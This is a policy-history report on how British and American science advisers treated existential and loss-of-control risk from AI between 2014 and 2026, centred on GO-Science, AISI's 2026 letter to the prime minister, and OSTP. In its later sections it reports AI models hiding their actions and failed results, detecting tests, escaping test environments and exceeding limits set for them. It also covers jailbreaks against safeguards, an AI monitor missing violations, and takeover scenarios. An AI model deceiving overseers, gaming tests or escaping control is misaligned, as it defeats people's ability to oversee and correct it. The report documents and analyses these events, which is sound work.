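Obama said in an interview that he had told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He was more concerned about hostile groups using AI to break into computer systems, for example to launch missiles or disrupt the stock market. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, reproduced this part of the interview. Ito said a few people saw a fairly high chance of general AI within ten years, but he thought it would take a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could monitor. Obama joked that somebody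 would just have to stay close to the power cord.

The joke assumes that a machine would let people unplug it, a problem Bostrom had called interruptibility. Obama also said more seriously, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that he saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. He thought that if it took three to five decades, later generations would see it coming and work out what to do. The council's plan is essentially the same, and it depends on someone monitoring AI progress.

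### Did the advice make a difference?

OSTP invited people who were worried about superintelligence, published their evidence and discussed the possibility of human extinction in an official report. This counts as policy attention at the level of mention. The subcommittee's instruction to watch for milestones comes close to the next level, staff or money, but it was one of several duties and had no budget of its own. The report led to no known decision about superintelligence.

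It is harder to show that the report made the government wait. Obama described his instruction to the security team two months before the report came out, so the report cannot have caused it. OSTP had been working on AI since at least May and might have influenced him earlier, but he could also have influenced OSTP, which served him and had little reason to publish a conclusion he disagreed with.

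The government would probably have done little about superintelligence anyway. Most AI researchers expected general AI to take decades, business groups opposed alarm, and no senior politician was pressing for action. The administration that took office in January 2017 had its own priorities. This fits Kingdon's finding that specialists have more effect on which policy options the government considers than on which problems it takes up.

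MIRI, one of the groups most worried about superintelligence, called the report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable". This response strongly supports OSTP's judgement in 2016, because the office had given its most concerned respondents much of what they asked for. It offers less support for the plan for later years, which relied on an interagency subcommittee to notice when the reasons for waiting no longer held.

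## What did British science advisers do with the risk between 2014 and 2025?

In 2014 Mark Walport, then Britain's chief scientific adviser, published a chapter by two outside researchers that warned of existential risk from AI. GO-Science's own paper on AI, published two years later, did not include that risk among the challenges it discussed. The office returned to the subject in 2023, when ChatGPT had made AI front-page news and the prime minister was taking an interest. As far as the public record shows, the office did little to draw the government's attention to the risk, but it supplied much of what officials then read about it.

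### The 2014 chapter

Walport called his annual report that year *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. People outside government wrote the twelve chapters of its evidence volume, and their views did not represent government policy. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of Oxford discussed engineered pathogens, AI and geoengineering in the tenth chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014). They accepted that technology had so far done much more good than harm. Average income in Britain had risen sevenfold in 150 years, and life expectancy had doubled. But they worried that this record was little guide to dangers nobody had faced before.

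They argued that such dangers are more likely to come from people than from nature. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping us out each century, our chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2000, or about 1.8 per cent, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. We have no similarly reassuring record for technology. Nuclear weapons were less than 20 years old at the time of the Cuban missile crisis, when John F. Kennedy later judged the chance of war to have been between one in three and even.

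Beckstead and Ord acknowledged that the evidence on AI was thin. In a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do most human jobs by 2050, and an 8 per cent chance that the long-run result would be an existential catastrophe. But only 29 people replied, and people who are good at building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. A 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but Beckstead and Ord objected that the panel had included nobody who was worried and had not explained its scepticism.

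They concluded that nobody could rule the risk out, and that the government should investigate it further and include it in horizon scanning. This modest request takes few resources and makes sense whether the survey or the panel was right. They also argued that governments must work out responses while the evidence is still speculative, which is more demanding and uncomfortable advice for an office that normally reports what somebody has measured. Their reason was that governments usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, which does not work if the first error is fatal.

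Beckstead and Ord expected governments to be slow to reduce existential risks. Every country benefits when one reduces such a risk, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The costs of regulation fall on particular industries, which will object, and many of the people who would benefit have not been born yet.

### What GO-Science left out in 2016

GO-Science's next substantial work on AI, *Artificial intelligence: opportunities and implications for the future of decision making* (2016), gives some idea of how far the chapter had influenced the office. The paper grew out of a seminar that Walport chaired with Mark Sedwill, the top official at the Home Office. GO-Science put it online on 9 November 2016 as *Artificial intelligence: an overview for policy-makers*, four weeks after the White House published its own report on AI.

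GO-Science's chapter on "new challenges" did not discuss superintelligence, to which the White House had given less than a page. It covered how AI might affect individual freedoms such as privacy, and who should answer for decisions that an algorithm makes. One of its examples was a university that trains an algorithm on past admissions and so repeats the prejudices of earlier admissions staff.

There was a reasonable excuse for this. The seminar had been about legal and ethical issues, and GO-Science said it was not trying to survey the whole field. The problems it chose were real, and some were already affecting people. Still, Walport was responsible for both publications. If he had taken up the 2014 recommendation with any enthusiasm, a paper introducing AI to policymakers would have been an obvious place to mention the risk, even if only to explain why it could wait.

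One GO-Science passage from 2016 came close to raising the long-term risk. GO-Science expected officials to keep a "human in the loop" when AI advised them, but recognised that this person could look reckless if they overruled the AI and things went wrong, and would not be overseeing it if they never questioned its advice. It treated this as a problem of accountability. By 2023 it was listing irreversible dependence on AI among the possible routes to catastrophe.

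### The government takes the risk "seriously" in 2021

More than a year before ChatGPT's release, the British government said in its *National AI Strategy* (2021) that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The Office for AI, a separate unit from GO-Science, wrote the strategy.

Under the strategy, the Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety, and the government would work with defence officials, security officials and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. The government also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly, which is close to what Beckstead and Ord had asked for seven years earlier. Many other people had made the same case by 2021, and Ord had also made it in evidence to the House of Lords, so the resemblance is not evidence that their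 chapter was the source.

The strategy listed the two actions without a deadline, whereas the White Paper on regulation was due in early 2022 (and was published more than a year late). James Phillips, a former technology adviser in No 10, thought ministers were not paying enough attention to the subject. He wanted them to do more, so he was not neutral, but he had seen from the inside what they spent their time on. On the report's scale, the strategy clearly counts as a mention and at most as a promise of staff.

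### 2023 by date

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 29 March | The government publishes its White Paper on AI regulation |
| April | Angela McLean takes over as chief scientific adviser, and GO-Science starts consulting experts on AI |
| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
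| 30 May | Researchers and company heads sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
| 7 June | Sunak announces the AI Safety Summit |
| September | GO-Science finishes its expert work |
| 25 October | The government publishes GO-Science's paper on future risks |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |
| 24 November | GO-Science tries out its scenarios on some permanent secretaries |

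No 10 first acknowledged that AI might threaten human existence after the meeting on 24 May. According to the joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak and the company heads discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". By then the government had already set aside £100 million for the taskforce that later became AISI, although the taskforce was also meant to help Britain use AI in public services. GO-Science did not publish anything on the subject until five months after the meeting.

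### What GO-Science told the summit

GO-Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) accompanied a longer UK Government paper for the summit. McLean described the longer paper to a House of Lords committee as "a sort of call to arms" and her office's annex as "honest brokerage". The difference shows in the annex's summary, where GO-Science wrote that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, and in the next sentence that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

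GO-Science reasoned that to cause an existential catastrophe, an AI model would need some control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and would have to use them while defeating attempts to stop it. It described three ways this might happen, only the first of which requires an AI system that resists its operators. A misaligned system could pursue a goal that harms people and avoid being switched off. One company could get so far ahead that its model ends up running many key systems, which then fail together. Or people could gradually hand over critical systems to AI until they depend on it, do not understand it and cannot take back control.

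GO-Science also listed abilities that would make a catastrophe more likely if an AI system had them, including copying itself to other computers, improving itself, and behaving differently when it detects a test. The experts broadly agreed on this list but disagreed about whether such abilities could appear without anyone designing them. This matters for regulation because a ban on building a dangerous ability does not help much if the ability appears by accident. The experts also disagreed about whether developers could build a reliable off switch.

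The experts disagreed just as much about general AI. Some expected more computing power and data to be enough to achieve it, while others thought it would take new technical breakthroughs. GO-Science pointed out that many of those who said general AI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and that independent researchers could not usually inspect the models. The warning was useful, though GO-Science had itself consulted the industry heavily. Seven of the 50 people named in its acknowledgements worked at Google DeepMind, including its head, Demis Hassabis.

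McLean later told the Lords committee that the disagreement among the experts was not between companies and universities. She attributed the range of opinion to a shortage of evidence and expected new models to settle some of it.

GO-Science handled the dispute over general AI well by arguing that a model's danger depends on what it can do and how people use it, rather than on how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A minister who thinks general AI is impossible can still accept that a model might help someone attack a power grid.

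Its conclusion on existential risk was less helpful. Beckstead and Ord had also said that nobody could rule the risk out, so the official position had hardly moved in nine years. "We cannot rule it out" is equally true of a 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in a million chance, which call for very different budgets. Ministers were also told that many experts thought the risk highly unlikely, but not how many disagreed or how far apart the experts' views were.

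The UK Government paper was not meant to recommend policy, but in it GO-Science listed measures that could reduce the risk. Two of these would require developers to report when they train very large models and to carry out safety assessments. Three years later, in September 2026, a House of Commons committee chair was still asking ministers whether voluntary commitments were enough, so these ideas had not become general legal duties in Britain.

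### Did the advisers create the attention?

GO-Science started work on its advice in April 2023, before No 10 spoke of existential threats, so the timing allows for some influence. McLean was in close touch with the officials in charge of AI policy and might have helped to persuade them in private. But the finished advice came out in October, after Sunak had met the company heads, paid for a taskforce and announced a summit, so it could not have caused any of these.

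There is also no public record of the office influencing Sunak's decision to act. The record of the May meeting lists three companies and no science adviser, and McLean had not spent any time alone with Sunak by July. The office may have given advice on AI that it did not publish. In the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), McLean said of its work on biotechnology supply chains that "we publish it internally, not necessarily always externally". The public evidence suggests that the influence came from the companies.

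Of the other possible causes, the release of ChatGPT best explains the timing. Britain had the warning in 2014 and an official acknowledgement in 2021, but neither led to anything like the events of 2023. By then, ministers could try the technology themselves. But ChatGPT was available in dozens of countries, so it does not explain why Britain in particular called the first global summit on AI safety. Having a chief science adviser does not explain this either, since Australia, Canada and New Zealand have comparable posts.

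Sunak's interest and the companies' access to him better explain why Britain moved first. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, and Hassabis could make his case directly to the prime minister as well as to GO-Science. The open letters probably mattered less. Britain did not adopt the pause called for in the March letter, and the May statement on extinction came out six days after the Downing Street meeting. The statement may, however, have encouraged Sunak to announce the summit a week later.

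Events after Sunak lost office in July 2024 also suggest that the attention came from politicians. McLean stayed in her post, so the government's interest in catastrophic risk should have held up if her office had been driving it. Instead, the new government put more weight on growth, and the analysis of chronic risks that GO-Science produced with the Cabinet Office in 2025 did not name loss of control. But the taskforce's successor, AISI, survived the change of government. Setting up such a body may require a prime minister's enthusiasm, but officials can keep the body running without that enthusiasm.

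The case that GO-Science supplied the content is much stronger. Its paper appeared a week before the summit as part of the government's package, and it gave the range of expert opinion to delegates who might otherwise have read only the call to action. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), McLean also suggested experts for AISI to consult, encouraged her counterparts abroad to join the panel for what became the International AI Safety Report, and represented Britain on that panel herself. Most of this comes from her own testimony, but it is specific and much of it would be easy to check.

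The paper also included short versions of the five scenarios, which GO-Science kept using after the summit. When McLean's team tested them on permanent secretaries three weeks later, one official thought the market would sort everything out, and another wanted to design AI systems to regulate other AI systems. McLean thought the AI "Wild West" scenario had probably been the most challenging for them, while her own least favourite was the one in which AI disappoints.

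This fits Kingdon's finding that politicians set the agenda while specialists shape the options. The government also chose the paper's subject. GO-Science adopted ministers' definition of "frontier AI" as the most capable general-purpose models, so it left most present-day harms to other publications.

### Did the summit crowd out present harms?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 unions, campaign groups and researchers criticised this choice in a letter to Sunak, saying the summit had marginalised the people AI was already affecting, such as workers managed or dismissed by algorithms. Some of the experts GO-Science consulted had made a similar point.

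At the Lords hearing four weeks later, Lord Kamall put nearly the opposite criticism to McLean, that policy had swung from innovation to risk. She replied that the government had to balance short-term safety problems such as bias and disinformation, longer-term safety, and "the massive opportunities". She said there was "plenty of focus" on keeping them in balance.

Her other answers give the critics some support. She said that her part of government had spent "so much of the summer" on the summit, which was time those officials could not spend on other work. She was not "completely happy that we are doing enough about" disinformation before the next general election. Speaking for herself rather than GO-Science, she wanted a public information campaign to show people how others might try to trick them. When the Bishop of Leeds pointed out that AISI had no ethicist on its board, she agreed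 and offered to suggest one.

None of this shows that the government would have done more about disinformation without a summit. It might simply have done less about AI. GO-Science had also warned against the neglect that critics feared, writing that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be "inefficient", and that working on today's harms was good preparation for some later ones. The White House had said much the same in 2016. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of Sunak's agenda for the summit than of the advice he received.

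McLean was less convincing when the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked for her view of effective altruism. She called it "a side issue about lifestyle" and preferred to leave it out. But donors linked to the movement had funded most of the taskforce's first partners, and a chief scientific adviser's job includes making sure that advice comes from a wide range of people.

### Why there were no warning signs to watch

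Baroness Fraser asked McLean whether Britain had warning indicators for AI catastrophes, as it does for pandemics. McLean said it could not have them yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the steps between present AI and a disaster. By contrast, Britain had reported a human case of swine flu the day before, and McLean, who had studied infectious diseases, said she could describe in detail what would have to happen for it to become a pandemic.

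McLean told the peers that the government had published a risk register for large language models. She later corrected the transcript to say that the document was an ordinary pre-summit publication and that DSIT planned to publish a register in 2024.

McLean differs most from Beckstead and Ord in how she responds to the lack of indicators. They wanted the government to prepare responses before it had the evidence. McLean wanted better evidence first, from properly designed experiments that other scientists could repeat, and she said this part of science did not yet have a tradition of such experiments. Both could be right, since a government can draw up emergency powers while its scientists run tests. But an office that waits for an engineer's description before it recommends anything costly could wait too long, because the description may be complete only once the dangerous system exists.

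McLean compared AI testing with drug testing. A new drug is tested in test tubes, then usually in animals, then in a very small number of people. Some people had told her that drug regulation was a poor model for AI, but she found the comparison useful for showing how much was missing. In November 2023 AI testing had no equivalent of even the test-tube stage, and she expected AISI to invent one.

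## What changes when a government's advisers test AI models themselves?

McLean expected AISI to invent the early stages of testing that AI lacked in 2023. Three years later, the institute tests the newest models and reports to the prime minister. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, read MPs part of a letter from AISI's directors and warned that AI might soon develop without human control. AISI's tests are good evidence that current safety methods are weak, but its directors relied heavily on figures from the companies for the more alarming claim that AI may soon build its own successors.

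### Testing models instead of reviewing research

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to Rishi Sunak's May 2023 meeting with the heads of the leading AI companies, though its funding came earlier. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". At the time, the government had hardly anyone who could check what the companies told it.

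The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for testing AI models inside government. The first was that some tests need secret knowledge, since officials can't judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon unless they know how such weapons work. The second was that ministers could not regulate AI well until the government understood it better.

AISI tests models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before their wider release, according to Eastern Eye. In recent tests, models attempted cyber attacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, all without being told to. An office that only reviews research might have waited months to learn this, and would have depended on the companies to publish it.

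The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures how abilities change over time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. To measure autonomy, AISI tests the basic skills that more dangerous abilities depend on, and gives models simplified versions of doing AI research and copying themselves to other computers. This is roughly the test-tube stage that McLean found missing, and as with test-tube results, success doesn't prove that the same thing would happen outside the test.

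AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general ways round a model's safety rules, and the trends report shows that these have become harder to find. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual criminal but won't deter a hostile state. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

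Outside scientists cannot fully check these results because the AI Security Institute does not publish all its methods, saying its work is too sensitive. This is reasonable for tests involving weapons, but McLean had wanted experiments that other scientists could repeat, and the institute can offer that for only part of its work.

Running tests costs far more than reviewing papers. The Budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The government has not said how much of this is for AISI. One per cent of the £500 million would pay for 19 years of the small AI unit that Toby Ord proposed in 2021.

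### AISI and the AI Taskforce

In July 2026 Burnham decided to move responsibility for AISI from the science department to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses his AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) sets out the arrangement. Patrick Vallance chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo.

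The taskforce's job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, so it is not an advisory office. It is modelled on the Vaccines Taskforce set up during the pandemic, and is meant to spread AI through public services and help the economy grow. Vallance gave independent advice as chief scientific adviser, but he now has a programme to deliver. The July announcement contained one sentence about AISI and did not mention loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

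The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, which should help its findings reach him. It also puts the people who look for dangers beside a team that wants AI in use quickly. If AISI found that a model was unsafe to use in hospitals, for example, that finding could delay the taskforce's work. Jade Leung now has a role in each, which links them.

### 28 to 30 November 2026

On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how much the pace of progress worried them, and what governments should do. He planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI in the following days. He had also been talking to AISI.

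On Sunday the director of the AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

On Monday Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Liam Byrne, whose own committee had published a report on AI safety a fortnight earlier, asked him about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham quoted two passages from the letter and promised to publish it that afternoon. He wanted people to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). No 10 published the letter within hours, and AISI released a technical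 primer on the same subject.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, over which Britain presides in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails:

- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
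- **Verification.** Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit.** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

He asked AISI to publish details of possible international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

### What the directors told Burnham

De Zoete and Burnikell began by noting that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They considered it highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether it would lead to recursive self-improvement, but thought that prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

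The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* explains how AI could speed up its own development. AI agents already write and run code, repair research systems and carry out experiments. On some projects they also propose and test ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. If better AI does more of the research, and the research produces better AI, each round can speed up the next. Developers would then have less time to test each model. Each generation of AI would also have more influence over the next, so people might have less say in how new systems behave. The institute adds that progress could also slow down.

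In the second part of the letter, the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would work on much more capable systems. So AI could take over more of its own development while people became less able to monitor it.

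De Zoete and Burnikell told the prime minister they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and they explained why. This goes further than GO-Science did in 2023, when it could not rule out an existential threat.

None of the published quotations from the directors' warning gives a probability or a date, and GO-Science's 2023 warning lacked them too. The directors could have given a range, even one as wide as 5 to 50 per cent by 2030. That would have conveyed their uncertainty just as well and given Burnham a better idea of how much to spend.

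### Which claims rest on AISI's own tests?

AISI has its own evidence that safety methods are weak. It has got past every system's safeguards, and it also evaluated GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for safety violations, it missed known violations in 19 per cent of them, and in 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

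This weakens the case for using AI to supervise AI, especially because the reviewer did worse when it had extra information. AISI also found that Astra identified its situation as a possible test in 85 per cent of runs, which makes the institute's more reassuring findings harder to trust.

AISI has also measured how fast AI is improving at cyber security, and had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to less than five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Task length grows about 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five. This is evidence that progress has sped up, but not that AI's contribution to research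 is the reason.

The directors turned to the companies for that. Anthropic reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. No independent party has audited either figure. OpenAI's figure also measures how much its researchers use AI, and they could use it heavily without making discoveries much faster.

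METR has studied Anthropic more closely, with access to internal information. It estimated that the company's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with "substantial uncertainty". On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.8 of the rise in pace from 1 to 2, so without its help the scores would have improved only 1.2 times as fast as before.

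Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, shortly before selling shares to the public. He also regards recursive self-improvement as a speculative idea that helps sustain the AI boom. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a very different conclusion from the same report. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the pace because of AI. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the study, thought the company had probably crossed that threshold already.

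Salvaggio's criticism is a good reason to doubt the exact numbers but a weaker reason to dismiss the trend, because AISI's cyber measurements also show progress speeding up, and a company that misleads investors in a share filing can face legal action. Still, on the question that mattered most to Burnham, AISI, much like GO-Science in 2023, had to judge other people's figures, some of which came from companies with money at stake. To measure the effect itself, AISI would need to examine the companies' internal research as well as test their models.

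### Did the letter change policy?

The advice's effect on what Burnham said is unusually well documented. The directors wrote to him on Sunday, and on Monday he told MPs what they had concluded. The effect on policy is much less clear, because several of the measures No 10 announced predated the letter.

| Action | Level of policy attention | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Burnham warns of a "dangerous tipping point" | Mention | The day after the letter |
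| AI becomes a priority for Britain's G20 presidency | Mention | Apparently before the letter |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | Money | Before the letter |
| AISI prepares international standards | Staff | Announced the day after |
| Officials review the attack on the welfare ministry and all departments' cyber defences | Staff | Announced by the day after, in response to the attack |
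| Burnham sets up a Cabinet committee on AI | Decision about how government works | Announced the day after |
| The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill toughens rules for essential services | Decision, once Parliament passes it | The bill predates the letter |

The G20 entry is uncertain because it depends on Byrne's remark that Burnham had "already said" AI would be central to the presidency. The Cabinet committee is the announcement most likely to reflect AISI's influence, but Burnham may have planned it before Sunday. So the letter could have been a reason for the announcements, or partly a way of presenting them. Even if the announcements were planned earlier, AISI might deserve credit, since Burnham had spoken to the institute in the preceding days and the letter may have repeated what he had already heard.

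There were many other reasons to act. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham told MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, though investigations were still under way. He said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had warned Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

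Ministers had been worried about this since at least April, when Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that AI was becoming able to find weaknesses that only rare experts could find before. A minister who had never heard of recursive self-improvement would probably have ordered the same cyber reviews after the November attack.

The July break-in at Hugging Face was closer to what de Zoete and Burnikell described, because the OpenAI agents had got past limits that people set for them. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. The technology outages in November added to the alarm but are poor evidence of danger from AI. The Associated Press reported that month that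 the authorities and companies had found no sign that a cyberattack had caused them.

The companies had been giving similar warnings for months. In September, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Slashdot, *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively*, 2026). In the same month, several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded by urging immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. So other leaders had called for human control before Burnham did, and AISI was not the only body telling him about the danger.

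AISI's clearest contribution was probably to make the warning easier to believe. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) points out that AI companies warn about self-improving AI while working to build it. A prime minister who repeated those warnings on the companies' word alone could look naive, or as if he were advertising their products. Sunak had little more than the companies' word in May 2023, whereas Burnham could quote officials who had tested the models and had no financial stake in the companies.

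No new legal duty on AI developers followed. Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it does not stop a company from letting AI build its next model. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for such regulation relied on hypothetical abilities in 2024 but no longer does. Business Quarter reported in December 2026 that Burnham wants international principles first.

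### Companies control access to their models

AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. If a company that emphasises safety so much can withhold a model, AISI can't count on access from any developer. Its staff might also be reluctant to criticise a company that could respond to a harsh report by delaying access to its next model.

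There is little sign so far that AISI has become lenient with AI companies. It told the prime minister that no company knew how to make its models behave reliably, and its findings on Astra were embarrassing for OpenAI. Companies also benefit from cooperating, because AISI finds faults that they can fix before customers or criminals find them. Refusing can bring unwelcome political attention. After the Financial Times report, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the Commons.

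Those incentives are weakest when access matters most, because a company that had built a dangerous model, or was in a close race, would have the strongest reason to keep testers out. AISI could buy access once the model was on sale, but that would be too late if the company had already used the model internally to build its successor. Testing before release was designed for products, and the danger described in the letter could arise before a product exists.

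A law could require companies to let AISI test models they want to sell in Britain. The government had already promised to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to a 2025 brief by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the government to go further and license developers. A testing requirement would be harder to enforce for a model that an American company keeps for its own researchers in California, which is a good argument for including independent checks in an international agreement.

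### Who decides when the advice comes out?

Burnham published the letter on the same day as the announcement it supported. Nothing suggests that he changed its contents, but he chose when to publish it and could have kept it private. The public cannot know whether AISI sent him similar warnings in the summer, when his government was talking mostly about opportunities. MPs also find it hard to ask. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

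Other advisers face this problem too. McLean would not promise in 2023 to be open about advice that ministers had ignored, and advisers may write blander letters if they expect every one to appear in the newspapers. AISI also publishes some work, such as its trends report, without waiting for a crisis. A published letter can be awkward for the minister who released it. MPs can now ask Burnham why he is relying on voluntary cooperation when his own testers know of no method that makes AI models reliably safe.

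AISI could reduce the problem by writing to the prime minister on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, and publishing each letter within a few weeks. If a letter contained secrets, a parliamentary committee could read the full version in private. Ministers would still hear urgent warnings first, but they could no longer choose which regular assessments the public sees.

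## What have presidential advisers in the United States done about the risk since 2016?

An American president has even more control over scientific advice than a British prime minister, because presidents choose their own science advisers and can leave the posts empty. Since 2016, OSTP and the outside panel PCAST have mostly worked on the AI issues that interested the president. These were competition with China under Donald Trump, civil rights and then safety under Joe Biden, and competition again when Trump returned. In September 2026 Trump took up AI safety, and within a month his officials had decided to ask PCAST for a report on AI risk.

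### Trump's first term

Trump left OSTP without a director until January 2019, when the meteorologist Kelvin Droegemeier took over. PCAST had no members until October 2019. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, ran much of the White House's work on AI in the meantime and became US chief technology officer in 2019.

The advisers' publications were mainly about keeping America ahead in AI. White House guidance in 2020 told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold AI back, and PCAST recommended that year that federal spending on AI research grow tenfold over ten years. Neither dwelt on the possibility of people losing control of AI.

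The subject remained in a less prominent document, the national AI research plan. OSTP's June 2019 update kept safety as a priority and, like the 2016 plan, covered systems that can modify themselves. Congress then gave OSTP a permanent role in coordinating AI research through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the U.S. Code dates to 1 January 2021. Congress enacted it as part of a defence bill, overriding a veto that Trump had issued for unrelated reasons.

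### Biden's two approaches to AI

Biden gave his first OSTP director, the geneticist Eric Lander, a seat in the Cabinet. Lander resigned in February 2022 over his treatment of staff. The sociologist Alondra Nelson then led the office until that October, when it passed to Arati Prabhakar, an engineer who had run the Pentagon's research agency.

OSTP's best-known work on AI in this period was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published on 4 October 2022. Its five principles were that people should have safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, privacy, an explanation when a system affects them, and the option of dealing with a human instead. The blueprint was not binding, and it dealt with matters such as hiring, credit and policing, not with engineered pandemics or AI that resists its operators. This focus suited a president who had made racial equity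 an early priority, though the idea for the blueprint seems to have come from OSTP itself.

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. OSTP's next update of the research plan, published in May 2023, listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among the long-term dangers, which was more direct than anything in the 2016 plan.

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went much further, requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It defined risky models to include those that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception. The order was a policy decision that addressed both loss of control and catastrophic misuse.

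The science advisers had a modest role in carrying out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy wrote a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, so that suppliers would notice if someone tried to buy material for making a dangerous virus. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology was assigned a report on how AI could help scientific research, which it published in April 2024. A new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department was given the job of testing the most capable models.

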